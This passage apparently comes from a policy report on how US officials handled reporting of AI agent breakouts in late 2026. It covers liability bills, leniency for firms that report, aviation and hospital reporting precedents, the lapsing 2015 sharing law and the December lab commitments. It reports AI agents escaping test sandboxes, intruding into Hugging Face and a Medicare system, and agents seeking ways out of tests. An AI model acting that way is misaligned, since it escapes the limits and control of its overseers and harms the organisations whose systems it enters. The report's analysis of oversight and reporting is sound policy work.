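Some members of Congress did not want to wait for the courts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make developers liable for failing to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. On October 7, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat, evidently Trahan, had proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers. The same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI.

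The two liability proposals would handle the Hugging Face attack differently. Under the senators' bill, a court would consider whether OpenAI's limits were reasonable. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the model's own safeguards to measure how well it could hack, so it would have to argue that the sandbox was a sufficient limit. Under Trahan's draft, the quality of the sandbox would not matter, and the lawyers would argue about what harm the agents had caused and how much it cost.

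Trahan's approach, which lawyers call strict liability, would spare outsiders from having to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they have never seen. But because it would also make every disclosed breakout more expensive, a developer that found an intrusion nobody else knew about would have more to lose by reporting it, unless Congress paired the bill with a firm duty to report or a heavy penalty for concealment. Neither proposal was law when the task force met.

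### The arguments over leniency

The task force officials argue that fear of punishment keeps useful information hidden. Their argument is strongest where the information helps someone else. A bank that reports how an AI agent got in bears the whole legal risk, while other banks get most of the benefit, so without intervention companies will report too little. The 35 industry groups make a similar case for the 2015 law, and Zaheed Kara of GovAI proposed in September that governments try out safe harbors for early and candid reports. A temporary policy also lets agencies learn what kinds of breakouts occur before they decide what to punish.

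Leniency for developers may also require the government to give up few federal penalties, because no federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts and the hacking statute probably does not cover most of these cases. But developers would also gain little from leniency, since they were unlikely to be fined anyway. Banks, hospitals and power companies would gain much more, because their regulators can fine them.

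The main objection is that companies will take less care if they are less liable for carelessness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published a version of this objection the day after the meeting, in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, called it dangerous to limit the liability of large technology firms just as AI was finding software flaws at an alarming rate. He was criticizing a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would also restrict enforcement by the states. His concern applies less to the task force's advice, which could not stop victims from suing or states from investigating.

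Some of the worry remains, because a policy that waives penalties for whatever a company reports would also waive them for the missing login step. An agency could reduce that risk by waiving penalties for minor or unforeseeable failures and keeping them for reckless ones. But the trade-off can't be removed entirely, because a company unsure which kind of failure it had would still ask its lawyers whether to report it.

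People would also argue about what counts as "good faith." OpenAI waited at least four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and said it had wanted to finish investigating first. If the victim had been a federal agency, officials might have disagreed about whether the delay was good faith or a cover-up. Without a deadline in the policy, companies could wait about as long as they did before and still expect their liability to be limited.

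The recommendation also lacked obvious political support. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats planned to investigate AI firms and seek new rules after the summer's hacks, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. A promise of less enforcement would satisfy neither group, and no agency can promise companies that Congress won't demand their records.

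### Threat and promise

The November advice on reporting complements the October threat. Leniency encourages a company to report only if staying silent could leave it worse off, and a threat alone gives a company that is already late a reason to stay quiet. Prosecutors have long combined leniency with threats by offering a lighter sentence to the first member of a conspiracy who talks. For this to work here, agencies would need to say what happens to a developer that conceals a breakout, but the task force had named neither a penalty nor a statute that would allow one.

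If the task force used the word "voluntarily", it contradicted its leaders, who told developers in October that reporting was "not optional". The Justice Department's policy on corporate crime does not treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it to the department. An agency that copied that approach and took the October statement literally would exclude every AI developer from the leniency meant to encourage them to report. It could avoid this by protecting any prompt report, required or not.

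The advice is harder to reconcile with what Bessent told Congress. If developers behave safely because they are liable for what they build, limiting that liability makes them at least a little less safe. The administration could reply that it was limiting only action by agencies and leaving private lawsuits alone. That reply is consistent, but it means relying mostly on lawsuits by victims, who may not know that an agent was in their systems. It is also legally unsettled whether anyone owes them anything.

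## Whether protection from penalties brings in more reports

The task force expects companies to report more AI-related incidents if federal agencies penalize them less. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but governments have offered legal protection to pilots, air traffic controllers, hospitals and companies that share data on cyber threats. Some of these groups then sent thousands of reports, and others sent almost none.

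### A model of the decision to report

A company that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than staying silent. The cost of silence depends on how likely it is that someone will discover the incident anyway, and on how much the company will lose if that happens. The company therefore reports if

*R* < *p* × *D*

where *R* is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance of discovery and *D* is the cost of being found out.

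The figures in this example are invented. Reporting a breakout would cost a developer $10 million, of which $4 million is a federal penalty and the rest is lawsuits, lost customers and staff time. If the developer kept quiet and was found out, it would lose $20 million. At a 40% chance of discovery, silence costs $8 million on average, so the developer stays silent. If the agency waives the penalty, reporting costs only $6 million, so the developer reports.

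| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | With the penalty (reporting costs $10 million) | Without the penalty (reporting costs $6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 million | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 40% | $8 million | Stays silent | Reports |
| 60% | $12 million | Reports | Reports |

The waiver changes the company's decision only if the company puts the chance of discovery between 30% and 50%. At 20%, the company stays silent with or without the waiver. At 60%, it would have reported anyway, so the agency gives up $4 million and learns nothing extra.

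That range narrows as the penalty becomes a smaller part of the cost. If the penalty in the example were a seventh of the $10 million, roughly the federal fine's share of Equifax's main settlements, waiving it would matter only when the chance of discovery was between about 43% and 50%. Relief therefore brings in more reports only where federal penalties are a large part of the cost and discovery is fairly likely.

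Banks and hospitals face heavier federal penalties than AI developers do, so protection from penalties should affect them more. The chance of discovery also varies. OpenAI wrote at once to Hugging Face, which had already detected the intruder, but waited at least four weeks to tell Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. Both cases fit the model, but two cases prove little, and OpenAI gave another reason for the delay.

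The promise has less effect if companies doubt it. If the company's lawyers think the waiver has only a 50% chance of holding, reporting costs $8 million on average, which is no better than staying silent with a 40% chance of being discovered.

An agency can also penalize companies for concealing incidents. At a 20% chance of discovery, a company with a waiver would report if being found out cost more than $30 million. Without the waiver, that cost would have to exceed $50 million, so a penalty for concealment works better alongside leniency. The agency must also deny leniency to companies that hide incidents. If the $20 million cost of being found out includes the same $4 million penalty and the agency waives it for everyone, being found out costs less too, and companies would report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 37.5%, up from 30%.

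The model leaves out companies that report because they think it is right. It also assumes that the company knows about the incident, but OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach for up to 54 days after it happened.

### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only internally, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. NASA began running it in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

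The FAA realized that people in aviation would hesitate to trust a program run by the agency that could punish them, so it brought in NASA, which does not regulate pilots, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, can report the mistake to NASA. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the pilot's name and the date, keeps no copy, and eventually destroys the original report. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if they can prove they filed the report on time.

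The pilot has 10 days to report, counted from the violation or from when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations. It does not cover crimes, accidents, cases that show a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the reports as evidence, except about accidents and crimes, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

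A pilot who files a report with NASA takes very little risk, because NASA does not tell the FAA who filed. The report also protects the pilot from a penalty if the FAA discovers the violation another way. A bank that followed the task force's advice and reported to its own regulator would take a much bigger risk, because it would be giving evidence to the agency that could fine it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X. General Aviation News (2025) reported that the work takes about 50,000 hours a year. Fewer than a fifth of the reports enter the program's database, so a large number of reports need not make the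 useful ones hard to find if experienced people sort them.

The growth does not show how much the waiver contributed. The FAA has offered protection from the start, so there is no earlier period without it to compare. Filing online has also become easy since then. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights.

### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark is a better test because it changed its rules twice in a few years. In 1997 its freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* by Christensen (2007), who was a director at the regulator.

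Denmark's parliament responded with a new law, which took effect in August 2001. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others must report safety incidents or face a fine. If they report within 72 hours, the authorities may not punish them for what they report. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions: accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. Anyone who breaches the confidentiality of a report commits an offense.

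Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from 15 to 980 in the first year of protection from penalties, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation-safety group. That figure, which advocates of such protection often quote, exaggerates the effect. All 15 earlier reports appear to have concerned aircraft that came too close together, and reports of that kind rose only to between 40 and 50. Most of the other 900 or so probably concerned lesser events that controllers had not reported before. A threefold rise is still impressive, especially for the most dangerous kind of event.

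Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase lasted, with the regulator receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

Immunity was one of several changes. The law also made it punishable not to report, and the controllers' employer held briefings, set up an investigation department and told staff what became of their reports. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. The fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality mattered a great deal, because Christensen mentions no change in penalties at that time.

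The Danish rules also make mistakes more likely to be discovered. Pilots and controllers both have to report, so a controller who lets two aircraft get too close can expect the pilots to report it. The controller gets immunity only by reporting it too.

The reports seem to have made flying safer in at least one way. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways mainly at one airport with a complicated layout, and the regulator ran a safety campaign. Recorded cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The early rise may only mean that more pilots were reporting. The later fall is more encouraging because overall reporting held up.

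### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Aviation regulators can remove most of what a pilot fears about reporting, because they control the pilot's license. A company also fears claims from customers, shareholders and state attorneys general, which a federal agency cannot waive.

Neither the American nor the Danish protection covers accidents. NASA passes reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them independently, and reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department. The task force wanted developers to report serious incidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face looks more like an accident than a near miss. An agency that copied the aviation rules closely would protect a developer that reported an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox, but might not protect one that reported the break-in.

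It would also be hard to hide who had sent a report. Any of thousands of pilots could have sent a note about a wrong turn on a taxiway, but only a few companies train the most advanced models. A description of the model and the test would often identify the developer even with the name removed, and competitors would be eager to work out who it was.

Pilots have a personal reason to want hazards fixed, since they may die in the next crash. When an AI agent breaks out, much of the harm falls on outsiders, who may not notice it. Radar and other crews, by contrast, often reveal a pilot's mistake.

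People also need time to trust a promise of leniency. The aviation waivers have no end date, but the task force proposed a term of 12 months or somewhat longer. GAIN Working Group E reported that even with a standing policy of punishing only reckless conduct, New Zealand's regulator did not expect to convince everyone while the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offense. American agencies would face the same doubt if they promised leniency without changing the underlying rules.

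### Hospitals and the errors they miss

Hospitals resemble AI developers more than pilots do, because they have lawyers and can face large lawsuits. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send error reports confidentially to specialist organizations and keeps most of this material out of court. It does not shield hospitals from regulators' penalties for the errors themselves.

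Many errors still go unrecorded. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) checked hospitals' own systems for cases of harm that the health department's inspector general had already identified, and half were missing. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that hospitals captured only 14%, but it counted only incident-reporting systems. The later study also counted other kinds of monitoring, so it is unclear how much hospitals improved.

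Even compulsory reporting worked badly in one very small sample. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and they reported five.

Fear of punishment does not explain most of the harm events that hospitals failed to capture. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Protection from penalties can't lead people to report something they didn't recognize as a problem. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

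Fear of punishment still affects reporting by people who recognize an error. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, a study of England's national reporting system, found more reporting where staff were less afraid of punishment. Hospitals with more reports also faced fewer legal claims, though this may be because well-run hospitals do better on both measures. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where reports rose by 33.6% after it introduced an anonymous, confidential system. In the study's own survey, 59.1% of nurses favored a no-blame policy and 48.7% wanted shorter forms.

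Penalties are only part of what people fear about reporting. The psychologist Patrick Hudson, writing about aviation in *Drawing the Line*, says they also worry about looking unprofessional and giving their superiors unwelcome news. An engineer at an AI developer could have both worries even if the company had complete immunity.

### Ten years of the 2015 sharing law

The closest American precedent is the 2015 sharing law, which protects companies that exchange threat indicators. The government's automated sharing program opened in 2016 with those protections in place, but almost all participants only received indicators that others sent. In 2017, 2 of 188 participants shared any with CISA, and in 2018, 9 of 252 did, according to the Homeland Security inspector general's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

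The legal protection made sharing indicators safer but did not make it worth the effort. Participants could receive indicators for free without contributing any. Some participants had technical problems, and CISA had no staff dedicated to the program in those two years. Of 17 participants the inspector general consulted, 11 said the indicators lacked the background information needed to act on them.

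The number of program participants from outside the federal government later fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The inspector general blamed CISA's poor outreach.

The number of shared indicators is a poor measure of companies' willingness to take part. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and FedScoop reported that CISA attributed the drop partly to one federal partner that had stopped sharing. It rose about tenfold in 2024, mostly because of one private company, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

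Many companies apparently still did not trust the law or did not know what was in it. In IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which collects findings from several inspectors general, the Justice Department's inspector general noted that some companies feared trouble with regulators if they cooperated with law enforcement. Some also thought that sharing threat information might raise antitrust problems, although the law contains an antitrust exemption. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall ever using information shared under the law as evidence. An unpublished recommendation is unlikely to calm companies' fears when a decade-old statute apparently has not.

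These figures cover only the indicators sent through one government program. Companies also share indicators through industry groups and security vendors. Sharing might have been even lower without the law, but the low participation shows that legal protection alone does not bring in much information.

### Would leniency make companies careless?

Leniency could also lead companies to spend less on preventing incidents. In the invented example, at a 40% chance of discovery, an incident costs the company an average of $8 million before the waiver and $6 million after it. A safeguard that costs $700,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 10 percentage points therefore saves an average of $800,000 a year before the waiver but only $600,000 after it. A company that considers only money would buy the safeguard before the waiver but not after it.

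The effect is worse for a company that would have reported anyway. If the chance of discovery is 60%, the waiver lowers the company's cost of an incident from $10 million to $6 million, and the agency gets no additional report. Some of the increase in reports after a waiver could come from additional incidents.

Supporters of protected reporting reply that protection can depend on conduct. An agency can require a prompt report, as the FAA and Denmark do, and refuse to protect reckless companies. If it treats operating without the safeguard as reckless, a company that skips the safeguard loses the waiver, so it again has a reason to buy it. GAIN Working Group E rejected a blanket amnesty because employees would not find it credible. In the foreword to the group's report, the psychologist James Reason estimated that aviation organizations judge only about 10% of the actions behind bad events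 to be blameworthy. If AI incidents were similar, an agency could protect most reports and still punish the worst conduct.

That reply is convincing where people agree on what recklessness is. One test in the aviation report is whether a colleague with similar training would have acted the same way. This works for air traffic controllers, who are numerous and follow detailed procedures, but it works less well for AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave agents live internet access during tests until their own incidents made them stop, so both might pass if judged only against each other. The federal practices of October 2026 would be a better standard because they advise companies to limit agents to approved destinations.

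The FAA's five-year condition would also help. An agency could waive the fine for a developer's first violation but still record it, then refuse to waive fines for any further violations in the next five years. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, so a developer like it could use up that protection quickly.

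## After the meeting: information sharing up to early December 2026

By December 7, 2026, 25 days after the task force met, no federal agency had announced that it would follow the advice to limit liability for companies that report AI incidents. Congress had not renewed the 2015 sharing law, which was due to expire on December 11. The task force had made more progress with the accord. On December 3, the companies that signed it agreed to dates for carrying it out.

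An agency may have privately decided to go easy on companies that report attacks, but that wouldn't encourage companies to report if they didn't know about it. The law did not prevent agencies from acting faster. In 2020, the health department announced leniency on video appointments four days after Trump declared a national emergency over the coronavirus. But agencies were under far more pressure then, and in November 2026 they had no published text to adopt, so a few weeks of silence doesn't mean they rejected the advice.

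### The sharing law nears its deadline

Companies that wanted legal protection therefore still depended mainly on the 2015 law. The September stopgap, which EconoTimes identifies as Public Law 119-103, kept the 2015 law in force only through December 11.

The annual defense bill offered the best chance of a long renewal, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version extends the sharing law for ten years, while the Senate version omits the extension. Negotiators from the two chambers have to settle the difference, and the 35 business groups that wrote to them on November 1 argued that AI had nearly eliminated the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack.

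Senator Rand Paul had objected to earlier attempts to put a long extension into the defense bill. He wants an amendment that would make it illegal for officials to pressure social media companies over what their users post. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, told Roll Call that Paul was confusing the law with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. Paul accuses the agency of trying to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Trump administration agrees with much of that criticism, but its cyber officials asked Congress for a simple extension.

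Congress could also renew the law for a few months in another stopgap funding bill. In Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Senator Mike Rounds predicted a stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House had reportedly suggested March 31. A funding bill renews the sharing law only if Congress writes the extension into it, as it did in September.

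Neither route was certain to succeed as of December 7. *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Senate leaders wanted to combine the funding and defense bills in one package, while House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called the Senate's plan "a mess". The main dispute was over money for the war with Iran, so a law that almost everyone supports could lapse for an unrelated reason.

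The bills to renew the law would do little to adapt it to AI. Peters sponsored one that would extend the law unchanged through fiscal 2035, and another that would rename it and cover the weeks when it lapsed in 2025. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote a third bill, which would make some changes and also run through 2035. His committee approved it unanimously in 2025, but the full House never voted on it. Roll Call wrote that lawmakers might later negotiate a version that responds to AI.

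Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, would prefer a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to write such a version. He thinks the current definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would add distillation attacks, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Each question looks like ordinary use, and the attacker may have broken only the terms of service, which the 2015 law does not treat as a threat on its own.

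### What a lapse would change

Suppose an electricity company catches an AI agent probing its network on Friday afternoon, December 11. Its security staff want to send the agent's internet addresses to other utilities and to Homeland Security at once. Its lawyers would rather check the details first and send them on Monday, but the law expires over the weekend.

If the company shares the addresses on Friday, it keeps its protection, because the law still covers anything shared before the expiry date. On Monday it may generally still share them, but a court no longer has to dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing. Officials who receive a public-records request would need another legal ground for withholding the material. Regulators could also use anything the company sent in an enforcement case. That is probably the most serious loss for an electricity company, which can face heavy fines for breaking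 mandatory security standards.

Other losses are smaller than they look. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Their statement doesn't prevent private lawsuits, but it should reassure a utility that only wants to pass on a list of addresses. Federal wiretap law has its own exceptions for users who consent and for companies protecting their networks, so most monitoring could continue.

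The lawyers might also expect Congress to repair the gap afterward, as it did in February 2026. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing under the short extensions, but he thought the uncertainty had probably discouraged organizations from starting to share. That would be a real harm, but hard to measure, because nobody counts the companies that never join. Doc McConnell, of the security company Finite State, likewise called short renewals "counterproductive" in The IT Nerd (2026), *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*.

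### The December 3 deadlines

The September 29 accord set no dates for its four goals. Task force officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3 to set them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all four of the task force's leaders took part. Ashley Gold of Semafor first reported the story, based on an administration official's account, and the White House published the commitments on X that evening.

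| Goal of the accord | What each company agreed to do | How it could affect incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and monitoring | Announce a roadmap and timeline by December 31; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | The company may notice breakouts sooner |
| Internal safety team | Form it by December 31 | Staff outside the project may recognize an incident that others dismissed |
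| Outside auditor | Hire one by December 31 | The auditor may find an incident the company has not disclosed |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31 to review compliance | Directors may ask why nobody has told the victim |

None of these commitments requires a company to report an incident to the government or to the victim. Monitoring could still help the most, since much of the delay in the Medicare case came before OpenAI noticed the breach. An auditor could help once the company knows about an incident and has to decide what to say, but only if the contract lets the auditor see the logs and raise the matter with the board.

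The deadlines make the accord easier to check. In October nobody could say whether a company was late, but on January 1 anyone can ask it who its auditor is. Semafor, quoted by Political Wire, says the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", but the commitments remain voluntary and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and be on schedule even if the audit took two years.

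The monitoring commitment is also vague. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls will cover "critical areas" and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Ifeng, a Chinese news site relaying Semafor, noted that the critical areas still lacked a full definition. The accord had used "unintended" where the White House used "unexpected". The change may be careless drafting, but it matters a little, because by December developers had reason to expect that an agent might look for a way out of a test, even if they did not intend it to.

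### How warnings travel between developers and operators

The December 3 commitments concern what happens inside AI companies. A hospital or power company learns about a threat only if someone tells it, and by early December several channels for sharing this information existed or were planned.

| Channel | What it carries | Condition in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, the coordination group announced in July | Software flaws, many of them found with AI, and their patches | Working | It does not handle attacks in progress |
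| Sector information-sharing centers | Warnings and threat indicators within one industry | Working | They mainly serve their own industry, and small operators may lack the money or staff to take part |
| CISA | Alerts to operators; voluntary incident reports from them | Working, with fewer staff and fewer alerts | Mandatory reports await a final rule |
| Michael's reporting system | Developers' early warnings to the government | Planned, with no public starting date | It has no announced way to pass warnings to operators |

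The sector centers are the oldest of these. The federal government called for them in 1998, and banks opened theirs the next year. A bank that spots an attack sends the indicators to the center. Analysts there remove the bank's name if it wishes and forward the warning to other members, often the same day. Electricity companies, hospitals and water utilities have centers too.

Emergency services, one of the sectors the task force was worried about, depend heavily on an information-sharing center for state and local governments. The center lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging for membership. A large city can probably afford the fee, but a rural county that runs its own emergency call center may decide it can't. Such a county is also less likely to have staff who would recognize an AI agent in its logs.

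Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. That helps when a criminal blocked by one developer moves to another company's model, but it doesn't help organizations outside the forum, such as water utilities.

CISA works with every sector, so it should connect these groups. Daniel said that it was sending out fewer alerts, and blamed cuts in money and staff. He also pointed to a change at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now adds context, such as how severe a flaw is and which products contain it, to only some public records of software flaws. Small operators are getting less help in deciding which flaws to repair first, just as AI models and Gold Eagle are turning up more of them.

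Michael's system would fill the most obvious gap, the lack of a single federal office where developers can report a breakout. The White House commitments of December 3 did not address this gap. Reporting laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, but Fischer and Presta note that no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition of an incident.

Information also has to come from victims. A hospital that found an unknown agent in its network, as Hugging Face did, could call CISA or the FBI, but none of the four channels is designed to match an unexplained intrusion with the developer whose agent caused it. Michael's office could do this if it received both developers' reports and victims' indicators, but nothing officials have published about the system suggests that it will.

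### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI showed that developers can bring the government dangerous information without a legal duty or a promise of leniency. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they announced that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

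The companies told the US government about the weaknesses first. They did not name any algorithms or disclose their methods. According to their statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

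The government began to act before the public knew what the companies had found. On December 2, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The next day, the White House said the task force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", The Jerusalem Post reported. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and said it saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

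Secrecy is more justified here than for an ordinary bug. The maker of a flawed program can usually write a patch within weeks, but a weak algorithm may be in millions of devices from thousands of manufacturers, and replacing it takes years. Publishing the method now would help attackers long before most operators could protect themselves. Operators can also start without the details, because the remedy is to adopt existing standards.

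A power company with old equipment can't replace everything at once, and it can't tell which machines to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Secrecy also encourages guessing. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance. The government could reduce the problem by telling selected operators more in confidence, through the sector centers or CISA, but it's unclear whether it has.

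The episode is weak evidence about whether leniency would bring in more reports. No agent had broken into anyone's system, so neither company faced a victim or a fine, and the discovery was good publicity for their models' capabilities. A developer usually gets no such benefit from a breakout. But the case shows that the largest developers can reach the right officials when they want to, and that the government can check a technical claim, warn the operators of its most sensitive networks and brief an ally before the public announcement.

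### The next Congress, and a proposal in Britain

Democrats won the House and the Senate in November and will take control when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Starks (2026) reports in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the party's leaders on the homeland security committees were already preparing to examine the cuts at CISA and seek guardrails for AI.

The change removes one obstacle to renewing the 2015 law, because Paul will lose his chairmanship and with it much of his power to delay a renewal. Peters is retiring, so someone else will lead the committee. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the law unchanged. If Congress passes only another stopgap in December, a long renewal in the spring looks more likely than it has since the law first lapsed.

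A law requiring AI developers to report incidents would be much harder to pass. Every bill still pending when the old Congress ends expires, including Peters's, Garbarino's and the year's AI proposals, so sponsors will have to start again. Trump still opposed binding rules in late November, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber. Supporters might do better by attaching a narrow reporting duty to a bill he wants, such as the renewal of the sharing law, though that could make an uncontroversial bill controversial.

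In Britain, a House of Commons committee proposed mandatory incident reporting for AI in its November 2026 report *Guardrails for growth*. The existing duty to report leaks of personal data would miss most of the known breakouts. The government is free to reject the proposal. It normally answers a committee's report within two months, so its reply should come around January.
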